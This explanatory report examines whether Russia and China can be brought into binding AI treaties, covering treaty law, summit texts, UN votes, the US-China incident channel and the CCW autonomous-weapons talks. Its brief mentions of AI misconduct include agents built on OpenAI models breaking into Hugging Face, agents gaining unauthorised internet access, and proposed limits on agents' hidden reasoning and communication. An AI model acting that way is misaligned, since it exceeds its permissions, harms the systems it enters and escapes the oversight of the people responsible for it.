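# Can Russia and China be brought into binding international AI rules, and would they keep them?

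## What would make an AI agreement binding, and why do Russia and China matter to it?

Most international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are non-binding declarations and statements of intent, which states can breach without violating a legal duty. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. No such agreement yet limits what the major powers do with AI, and the prospects for one depend largely on the United States, China and Russia. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most capable models. Russia develops few, but it has a nuclear arsenal and uses AI-assisted drones in its war against Ukraine. The same questions apply to the United States, which has also resisted binding rules on AI and has withdrawn from arms-control treaties it had ratified.

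### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaties. Russia and China are parties to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states.

Negotiators must first adopt a text. By default this requires the consent of all of them, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Disarmament forums often choose a different rule. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so a decision fails if any participating state objects. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the peace institute Project Ploughshares, wrote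 in the defence-technology outlet C4ISRNET in late 2023 that the forum had largely stalled, in part because its members treat consensus as unanimity. A state that dislikes a future treaty may therefore never have to refuse to sign it, because it can block the text from being adopted.

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state, and signing it usually doesn't either. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature subject to ratification as an expression of willingness to continue with the process. Until the state ratifies, its only legal duty from signing is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

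A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, normally by depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal force as ratification.

A state may also try to join a treaty on its own terms by making a reservation, a statement at signing or ratification that excludes or modifies some of the treaty's provisions as they apply to that state. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so if one state exempts itself from a clause, the other parties owe it nothing under that clause either. Silence for twelve months normally counts as acceptance. Suppose a state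 ratified a ban on autonomous weapons with a reservation for those that defend its own territory. Other parties could object, but unless they also refused treaty relations with that state altogether, it would still be listed as a party, even though the ban might not cover its most important weapons.

The treaty must then enter into force under the conditions in its own text, typically a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no conditions, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States that haven't joined are not bound by a rule in the treaty unless it later becomes customary international law.

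Withdrawal also depends on the treaty's text. Most arms-control treaties have an exit clause. Where a treaty has none, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only in narrow cases, and the parties must not have foreseen the change. Rapid progress in AI would be hard to cite as such a change, because negotiators of an AI treaty could hardly claim later that they had not expected AI to improve.

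### Binding, verified, enforced

A binding rule creates a legal duty, whereas a state that departs from a guideline may break a political promise but no law. A document's title doesn't determine which of the two it contains. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document called "guidelines" could be binding if the states behind it meant to bind themselves. The test is whether states have consented to be bound, and to what. By November 2023, 31 states had joined the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that joined could abandon it at any time without giving notice.

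Legal force also does not guarantee verification, the collection of evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement, or enforcement, the penalties imposed on a state found to have broken it. The general law of treaties provides neither inspectors nor penalties. It mainly gives the injured side permission to stop performing. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others may do so unanimously, and a party that the breach especially affects may suspend its own duties towards the violator. Any party may suspend its own performance if a breach "radically changes the position of every party", which fairly describes cheating on an arms limit. Except in cases of special urgency, a state that wants to suspend or terminate must notify the others and wait three months for objections.

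This default remedy is awkward for AI limits. If a rival secretly trained a forbidden model, the law would release everyone else to train one too, and the limit would be gone. Negotiators who want a better remedy have to write it into the agreement.

### Three kinds of rule

"AI rules" covers at least three sorts of undertaking, which differ in what they ask and in whom they need.

Rules on how armed forces use AI might prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, or require that people keep control over the launch of nuclear weapons. The CCW's conference in Geneva in November 2026 concerns this kind of rule. Such rules need to include the states that fight, or prepare to fight, with the systems they cover.

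Limits on frontier development apply to the laboratories that build frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A limit could cap a model's training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or restrict what the model can do. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that leading states might agree to restrain AI agents' capacity for hidden reasoning or communication, for uncontrollably rapid automated AI research, and for attacks on critical infrastructure. One obstacle, according to the article, is that checking how a rival instructs and uses its AI systems may require monitoring so intrusive that it exposes secrets. These limits also require the participation of the states where the computing power is located.

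Duties to notify are much less demanding, because no state would have to give up a weapon or a model. A state would have to tell others when an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm across a border, much as states already warn one another of nuclear accidents. But the duty's value depends on governments' willingness to report their own failures, and it is most useful between states that might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

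### The one binding text so far

One treaty devoted to AI exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. The negotiations took two years and, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, included the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, names the 11: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

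The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is binding in form, but much of what it requires is close to a guideline. The official commentary, which Rotenberg reproduces, allows a party to rely on existing laws, administrative measures and even non-binding guidance. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

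More than two years after Vilnius, the convention is still not in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, that of the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU signed on the first day, but the European Parliament approved the convention only in 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United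 Kingdom. The United States also signed on the first day but has not ratified, so, like Russia and China, it is not a party.

Even in force, the convention would cover little of what the great powers compete over. It excludes national defence entirely. According to the commentary, that wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work, and other international law still covers military AI. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must respect international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exempts much of the work of training a frontier model. The only notification duty is to exchange relevant information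 "as appropriate".

Supervision is light. Each party reports on its own implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that, and sets up its own independent oversight body. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means they choose, with no compulsory court. A party may leave on about three months' notice. The Council of Europe was strict about reservations, allowing only a limited one for federal states, but the exemptions already let parties avoid most of what they could have avoided through reservations.

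Neither Russia nor China helped draft the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. China has never been a member and was not among the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations. Joining later would be hard for both, because a state that did not help draft the convention can accede only after it enters into force, by invitation, and with the unanimous consent of the parties. If Ukraine ratifies, it could veto any invitation to Russia. The convention's content probably deters China more than the procedure does. In the preamble, the signatories oppose using AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship, and article 5 obliges parties to protect the separation of powers, a principle that the Chinese Communist Party rejects.

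### Who has the capability

Treaties are easier to make among like-minded states. Marijan argued in C4ISRNET that allies readily make voluntary agreements and exchange information, but that states will most need clear rules and open channels during crises between adversaries. How much a particular adversary's absence matters depends on what that adversary can do.

Computing power is the best available measure for frontier models, and it is concentrated in the United States. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, in May 2025 the country had about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. China was second with 15%, which left about a tenth for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a different Epoch database, puts China's current share of computing power at around 11%, with an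 assumed rise to about 15% by 2031. These figures can't be read as a trend with Epoch's 15%, because they measure the electrical power chips use, regardless of how efficiently they use it. Data centres are also concentrated in the United States, which hosts 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

China is weaker still at making chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. US export controls are part of the reason. The estimate covers new production, not the foreign chips China already has.

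A small share of the world's AI chips does not mean an equally small share of AI capability. Chinese models trail the best American ones, but efficiency can make up for some missing hardware. According to the Stanford HAI report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model from outside China, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), largely because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. A few benchmarks are a narrow test and miss some advantages of the largest models. Still, a state with a seventh or an eighth of the world's AI computing power is well able to build a system that a limit on frontier AI would have to cover.

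Russia appears to do far less frontier AI training than China. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models by country, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute as of August 2026, while Russia shares the small remainder with every other country. The database covers only models that Epoch has recorded, so it could miss secret military systems, but a covert Russian programme on the American scale would need chips and power stations that are hard to hide.

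Russia matters more on the battlefield than in frontier AI. Its forces use very large numbers of drones in Ukraine, and some carry software that helps them find a target or stay on it after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Such drones need modest chips and cheap airframes, not a frontier data centre. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would leave out one of the few armies with long wartime experience of the technology, and Ukraine and its neighbours would have to decide whether to accept limits that their most likely enemy had refused.

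China therefore matters to all three kinds of rule, because it is the second power in frontier AI, it has one of the world's largest armed forces, and a serious failure of one of its advanced systems could reach other countries. Russia matters mainly to the military rules, and to notification when an incident involves its armed forces. A limit on frontier training could be mostly effective without Russia's signature, as long as others could not go there to train the models they had promised not to train at home.

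## What has China accepted and refused so far?

China has endorsed many non-binding commitments on AI but joined no binding agreement. This proves little, because China had no part in drafting the only AI treaty so far. Its choices among the non-binding texts and the rules it has proposed itself are more informative. The table lists both in date order, with the American response for comparison.

| Date | Text or proposal | Legal force | China | United States |
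|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Protocol on the use of autonomous weapons, in the CCW | Would bind its parties; never adopted | Supported | Did not support |
| February 2023 | Call to action, Hague summit on military AI | Non-binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | US-led Political Declaration on military AI | Non-binding | Did not join | Launched |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Non-binding | Launched | Did not endorse |
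| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Ministerial statement, Seoul AI summit | Non-binding | Did not sign | Signed |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Binding, not in force | Not a negotiating state | Signed, not ratified |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action, Seoul summit on military AI | Non-binding | Refused | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Non-binding | Agreed | Agreed |
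| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Non-binding | Signed | Refused |
| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Depends on its charter | Proposed | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | Pathways to action, A Coruña summit on military AI | Non-binding | Refused | Refused |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Non-binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Non-binding | Agreed | Agreed |
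| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Non-binding, unwritten | Published no military rule | Announced |

### A narrow ban on autonomous weapons

Of the three powers, only China has called for a binding rule on autonomous weapons. In a position paper for a CCW review conference in December 2016, it supported a protocol on their use, modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. Its delegation repeated the call in April 2018 and said China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development.

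Under such a ban, a state could still design, test, manufacture and stockpile the weapons. It would break the ban only by using them in war, when an opponent could rarely tell whether a person or a program had picked the target. Rivals would therefore have good reason to keep building their own. States have largely respected the laser protocol, which doesn't ban development either, but few armies had much use for a weapon designed to blind.

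China's definition narrows the ban much further. China set out five characteristics in 2018 and used them again in a working paper of July 2022, this time to define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- Lethality: the weapon has a large enough charge, and the means, to kill. Nearly every armed drone or missile meets this test.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task. If an operator watches the weapon and can step in, it falls outside the definition, even if the operator never does.
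- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it. A working recall command would be enough to exempt it.
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets. The laws of war already prohibit such a weapon, with or without AI.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people expected. Software that stays fixed after testing does not do this.

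On the usual reading, a weapon must meet all five tests to fall under China's definition. A drone that circles over a battlefield, detects an enemy radar and dives at it without human approval is what most people would call an autonomous weapon. It meets the first test and perhaps the second. But it fails the third if its operator can call it back, the fourth because it attacks only radars, and the fifth because its software does not change in flight. China could therefore sign a ban based on its own definition and keep the drone.

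The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the laws of war. A weapon that can distinguish tanks from buses but that nobody can suspend is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these definitions, and China has not explained how it should be treated. Armies that expect jamming are likely to want many such weapons.

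A narrow protocol could still be a start, since later negotiators could widen it, but China has not pushed hard for even that. For example, China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted in December 2023 to take up the subject.

### The summits

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023. The 28 signatory states and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate in studying the risks, but none of them promised to stop or change anything. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 without signing the ministers' statement, then signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. In New Delhi a year later, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration of voluntary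 measures. The Paris and New Delhi texts gave more space to access and development than to danger, and China has long argued that poorer countries should share in the technology.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI is a better test, because the forum and subject stayed the same while the texts became more specific. In The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States were among about 60 states that endorsed a general call to use military AI responsibly. The Seoul summit in September 2024 produced a more practical blueprint that covered risk assessments and human control over the use of nuclear weapons, among other things. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present supported the final document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

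China refused to endorse the blueprint in Seoul but accepted part of its content two months later. On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI. The American and Chinese accounts of the meeting both include the nuclear commitment, which the two governments had never made jointly before.

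The Lima statement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. AI could still interpret satellite images, warn of an incoming attack and recommend a response to a leader with minutes to decide. The statement created no legal duty and no way to verify compliance. China probably gave up little by accepting it, because no Chinese leader has shown any wish to let software start a nuclear war. Still, the statement was more specific than anything China had accepted at the military summits.

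### China's own proposals

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for testing and grading AI systems by risk, for human control over AI, and for a larger role for the UN. It also opposes exclusive blocs and efforts to obstruct other countries' AI development, a complaint about American export controls. The initiative is a policy statement that other states can support without taking on duties.

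In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. International organisations are usually founded by treaty, so this one could bind its members to pay dues and attend meetings without limiting any model or weapon. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries could give China votes and influence when others write the rules, but few of them could build a frontier model, so their membership would restrain little that worries Washington or Beijing.

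### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Biden administration held one round of government talks on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and the two sides announced no joint result. In May 2026, after President Donald Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington. *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, carried the Commerce Ministry's account. The ministry placed the dialogue within the economic and trade consultations, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips.

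Xi then met Trump at the White House on 24 September and urged that AI development remain "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published eight points of consensus the next day. The passages on AI nearly match. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The next exchange was due by November, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese points, as summarised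 in Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, also include a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting in November, and a channel for AI incidents.

The two governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Mint reported that the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the ministry kept writing "AI" in its own documents. The disagreement matters mainly because Washington had announced an agreement that Beijing did not confirm, and something similar happened again in Shenzhen.

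The two governments agreed to create a means of communication, but neither publicly accepted a duty to use it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

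Chinese state media soon suggested a duty to report AI incidents. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by the state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the negotiations who said that China and the United States planned to take up specific issues in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two countries first define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. It argued that the channel between the two countries could not remain a verbal promise, and called for more countries to have a voice in AI governance.

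This is the most demanding proposal on frontier AI to come from the Chinese side, but it came from a state-media account and does not commit the government. The American government was moving the other way. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to Zaobao.

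Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each country would need a domestic system that made large AI companies report them. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

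On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether the round took place that day or what it produced. The confirmed results of the dialogue are therefore a first session, a promise to meet again and an agreement to set up the channel, all from September.

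### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

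A rule that required a person to take part in any military decision that AI makes would cover individual strikes and could forbid a drone from choosing its own target. If the rule only required a person to approve the launch of a major operation, a general could order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to select their own targets. That is close to how armed forces already work, so this weakest version of the rule would change very little.

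The Chinese account contains none of the three. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* quoted the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal about AI in general and reported no joint rule. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems either.

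Xi had already used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative also contained it. Xinhua's report is therefore poor evidence that China accepted anything further in Shenzhen.

VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. International law does not require a binding agreement to be in writing, but neither president gave any sign of intending to create a legal duty. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" without listing them and spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a separate joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of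 international courts, and AI is not among them.

Xi may well have agreed in conversation that people should make the important military decisions, since Bessent was in the room and Xi had accepted a narrower version of the idea with Biden. Both governments put that version in writing in 2024, but in 2026 only the American side described a military rule, and it did not define a major action or sufficient human involvement. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As it stands, neither side could show that the other had broken it.

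A stricter version that required a person to approve each attack would take away some of the speed China's military wants from AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The requirement would also constrain the United States, where the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

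Work on preventing conventional military accidents has also been slow. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to speed up talks on military crisis communications. Officials met on 2 and 3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times attributed the delay to differing views within the US administration.

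### Does China want rules?

There is a reasonable case that China wants binding limits on AI. It supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons when the United States and Russia did not. It also signed the Paris AI summit declaration, which the United States refused to sign, and has asked for a larger UN role. Its state media have called for deadlines and consequences in incident reporting. Chinese leaders also have reasons to want limits. China is behind in frontier AI, so a rule that slowed the leader would help it. Its government is also so concerned with political control that it has little to gain from AI systems outside anyone's control.

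The other possibility is that China prefers texts that don't constrain it. If so, it should drop out as the texts become more specific. It did this at the military summits, endorsing the general call in The Hague but refusing the more practical documents that followed. Its proposed weapons ban also fits this explanation, since the ban would be formally binding but would prohibit almost nothing that an army wants.

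In its refusals, China seems to have been avoiding political commitments specific enough for others to quote against it. Fear of legal obligations does not explain them, since the blueprint China refused in Seoul was as non-binding as the call it had accepted in The Hague. Distrust of Western-led forums may explain some of the refusals but not all, because China signed at Bletchley and The Hague, which Western governments hosted. The American record has become similar to China's. Under Trump, the United States refused the Paris and A Coruña texts and endorsed the voluntary measures in New Delhi.

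China's preference for texts that require little of it explains its record on military AI better than a desire for rules does. The nuclear statement is a partial exception, because China accepted a specific commitment, though probably one it had no wish to break. The evidence on frontier AI is thinner. A duty to report incidents would be a real concession from a secretive government, but at present it might expose more American failures than Chinese ones. In the best-known recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A text requiring Beijing to tell Washington, within a fixed time, about a dangerous failure at a Chinese laboratory would be a harder test. Neither government has publicly offered the other such a text.

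## What has Russia accepted and refused so far?

Russia has accepted general, non-binding principles on military AI but opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. It has objected to new law on much the same grounds since the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began work in 2017. Its position has changed less than those of China and the United States. China calls for a ban, but one too narrow to cover most such weapons. The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons until 2024 and against them from 2025.

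### Russia's case against new rules

In a series of working papers for the expert group, Russia argues first that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, to call off attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and to take precautions. These duties fall on people, whatever weapon they use. Russia and the other parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check that a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. In a July 2022 paper on how international law applies to autonomous weapons, Russia saw no convincing grounds for further restrictions or prohibitions.

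Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules require a result but don't specify how much human control is needed to achieve it. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol fifty square kilometres for six hours and attack anything that looks like an armoured vehicle. The law forbids an attack on an ambulance, but it sets no limit on the search area or time and doesn't specify whether the officer must be able to call the drone back. A protocol could add such rules and ban some weapons outright. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict.

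Russia's second argument is that the subject is not ready for regulation. In November 2017 it wrote that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion, and that a ban could hold back civilian robotics, which uses the same technology. It also defined an autonomous weapon as an unmanned system "other than ordnance" that carries out combat or support missions without any involvement of an operator. A drone that dives into its target and explodes is arguably ordnance, so this definition could exclude the kind of weapon that both sides use most in Ukraine.

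The lack of examples was a fair objection in 2017 but is a poor one now. According to activists cited in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in conflict zones, though not widely.

A 2019 Russian paper argued that autonomous weapons could perform better than human operators, who make mistakes and act under fear or exhaustion. If so, a total ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But the same argument would support requiring proof that a weapon is reliable before an army uses it, and that requirement would also be a new rule.

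Finally, Russia holds that the CCW is the only proper forum, because it includes the main military powers and balances humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence. A treaty made elsewhere might well lack the states with the most advanced weapons. But Russia also has a veto in the CCW, so its support for the forum is weak evidence that it wants the forum to succeed.

### What Russia has joined

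Russia has accepted several non-binding texts on AI and autonomous weapons. In 2019 it joined the CCW's consensus on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. It accepted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and in 2024 it let the General Assembly adopt resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. In July 2025 it backed a statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes China, India and Brazil. The statement called for the UN to lead AI governance and for poorer countries to have a fair share in the technology.

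Russia has also consulted China on military AI. A Russian spokesperson said their meeting "confirmed the closeness of the Russian and Chinese approaches", according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the trade website CoinGeek. The two governments agreed to work together in the CCW's expert group, although they still differ over a treaty.

Russia's absence from the Western-led summits is weak evidence of refusal. The Netherlands did not invite it to the first summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and Britain left it out of the Bletchley summit later that year. Russia's votes at the UN are better evidence, because nobody can exclude it from them.

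### The votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote, considers disarmament resolutions each autumn before they go to the full Assembly. The table shows the committee's votes on autonomous weapons and its first vote on military AI in general.

| Vote | What the resolution did | For, against, abstaining | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
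| November 2023 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons | 164, 5, 8 | Against | Abstained | For |
| November 2024 | Set up consultations on autonomous weapons in New York | 161, 3, 13 | Against | Did not oppose | For |
| November 2024 | Asked for states' views on military AI | 165, 2, 6 | Against | Did not oppose | For |
| November 2025 | Urged the CCW to finish its text "with a view to future negotiation" | 156, 5, 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |
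| October 2026 | Called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

These resolutions don't bind anyone. Russia voted against even the early ones, which asked for little more than a report and a round of consultations and could not have restricted any weapon. It says the Assembly should not duplicate the CCW's work. But Russia also opposed the 2025 resolution, which asked the CCW itself to complete the text under discussion there, according to a description that Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, published before the vote.

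The United States changed its position under the Trump administration. The five states that voted against in October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining lets China keep claiming to support a ban without helping to bring one about.

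The Assembly has also opened a second set of talks, on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reported that a December 2025 resolution led to three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices. Delegates have no power to negotiate anything in an informal exchange of this kind.

### The expert group's last session

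From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's expert group had a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate did not decide in advance what kind of instrument it would be, so the result might or might not be a treaty.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin of Reuters in March that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set for a binding agreement. He said that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on, and that some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed.

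Before the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegations reach agreement by deleting whatever anyone dislikes. The group adopted a report by consensus on the last day, as its chair later told the conference's preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. So Russia and the United States both accepted a set of elements for an instrument. Shortly before the adoption, though, Turkey put on record that its consent depended on a particular understanding of those elements, according to another United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report heavily watered down and blamed both powers.

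The most detailed account of the November conference, much of which took place behind closed doors, is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The news agencies confirm the outline and result of the conference, but several of the drafts and remarks below come only from his account.

### The dispute over observers

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. The week before, two annual meetings were held on older CCW protocols, which deal with mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war. Both ended without an agenda because Russia would not agree to one unless the other parties restricted when observers could speak. Under Russia's conditions, described in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), observers would speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a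 non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end.

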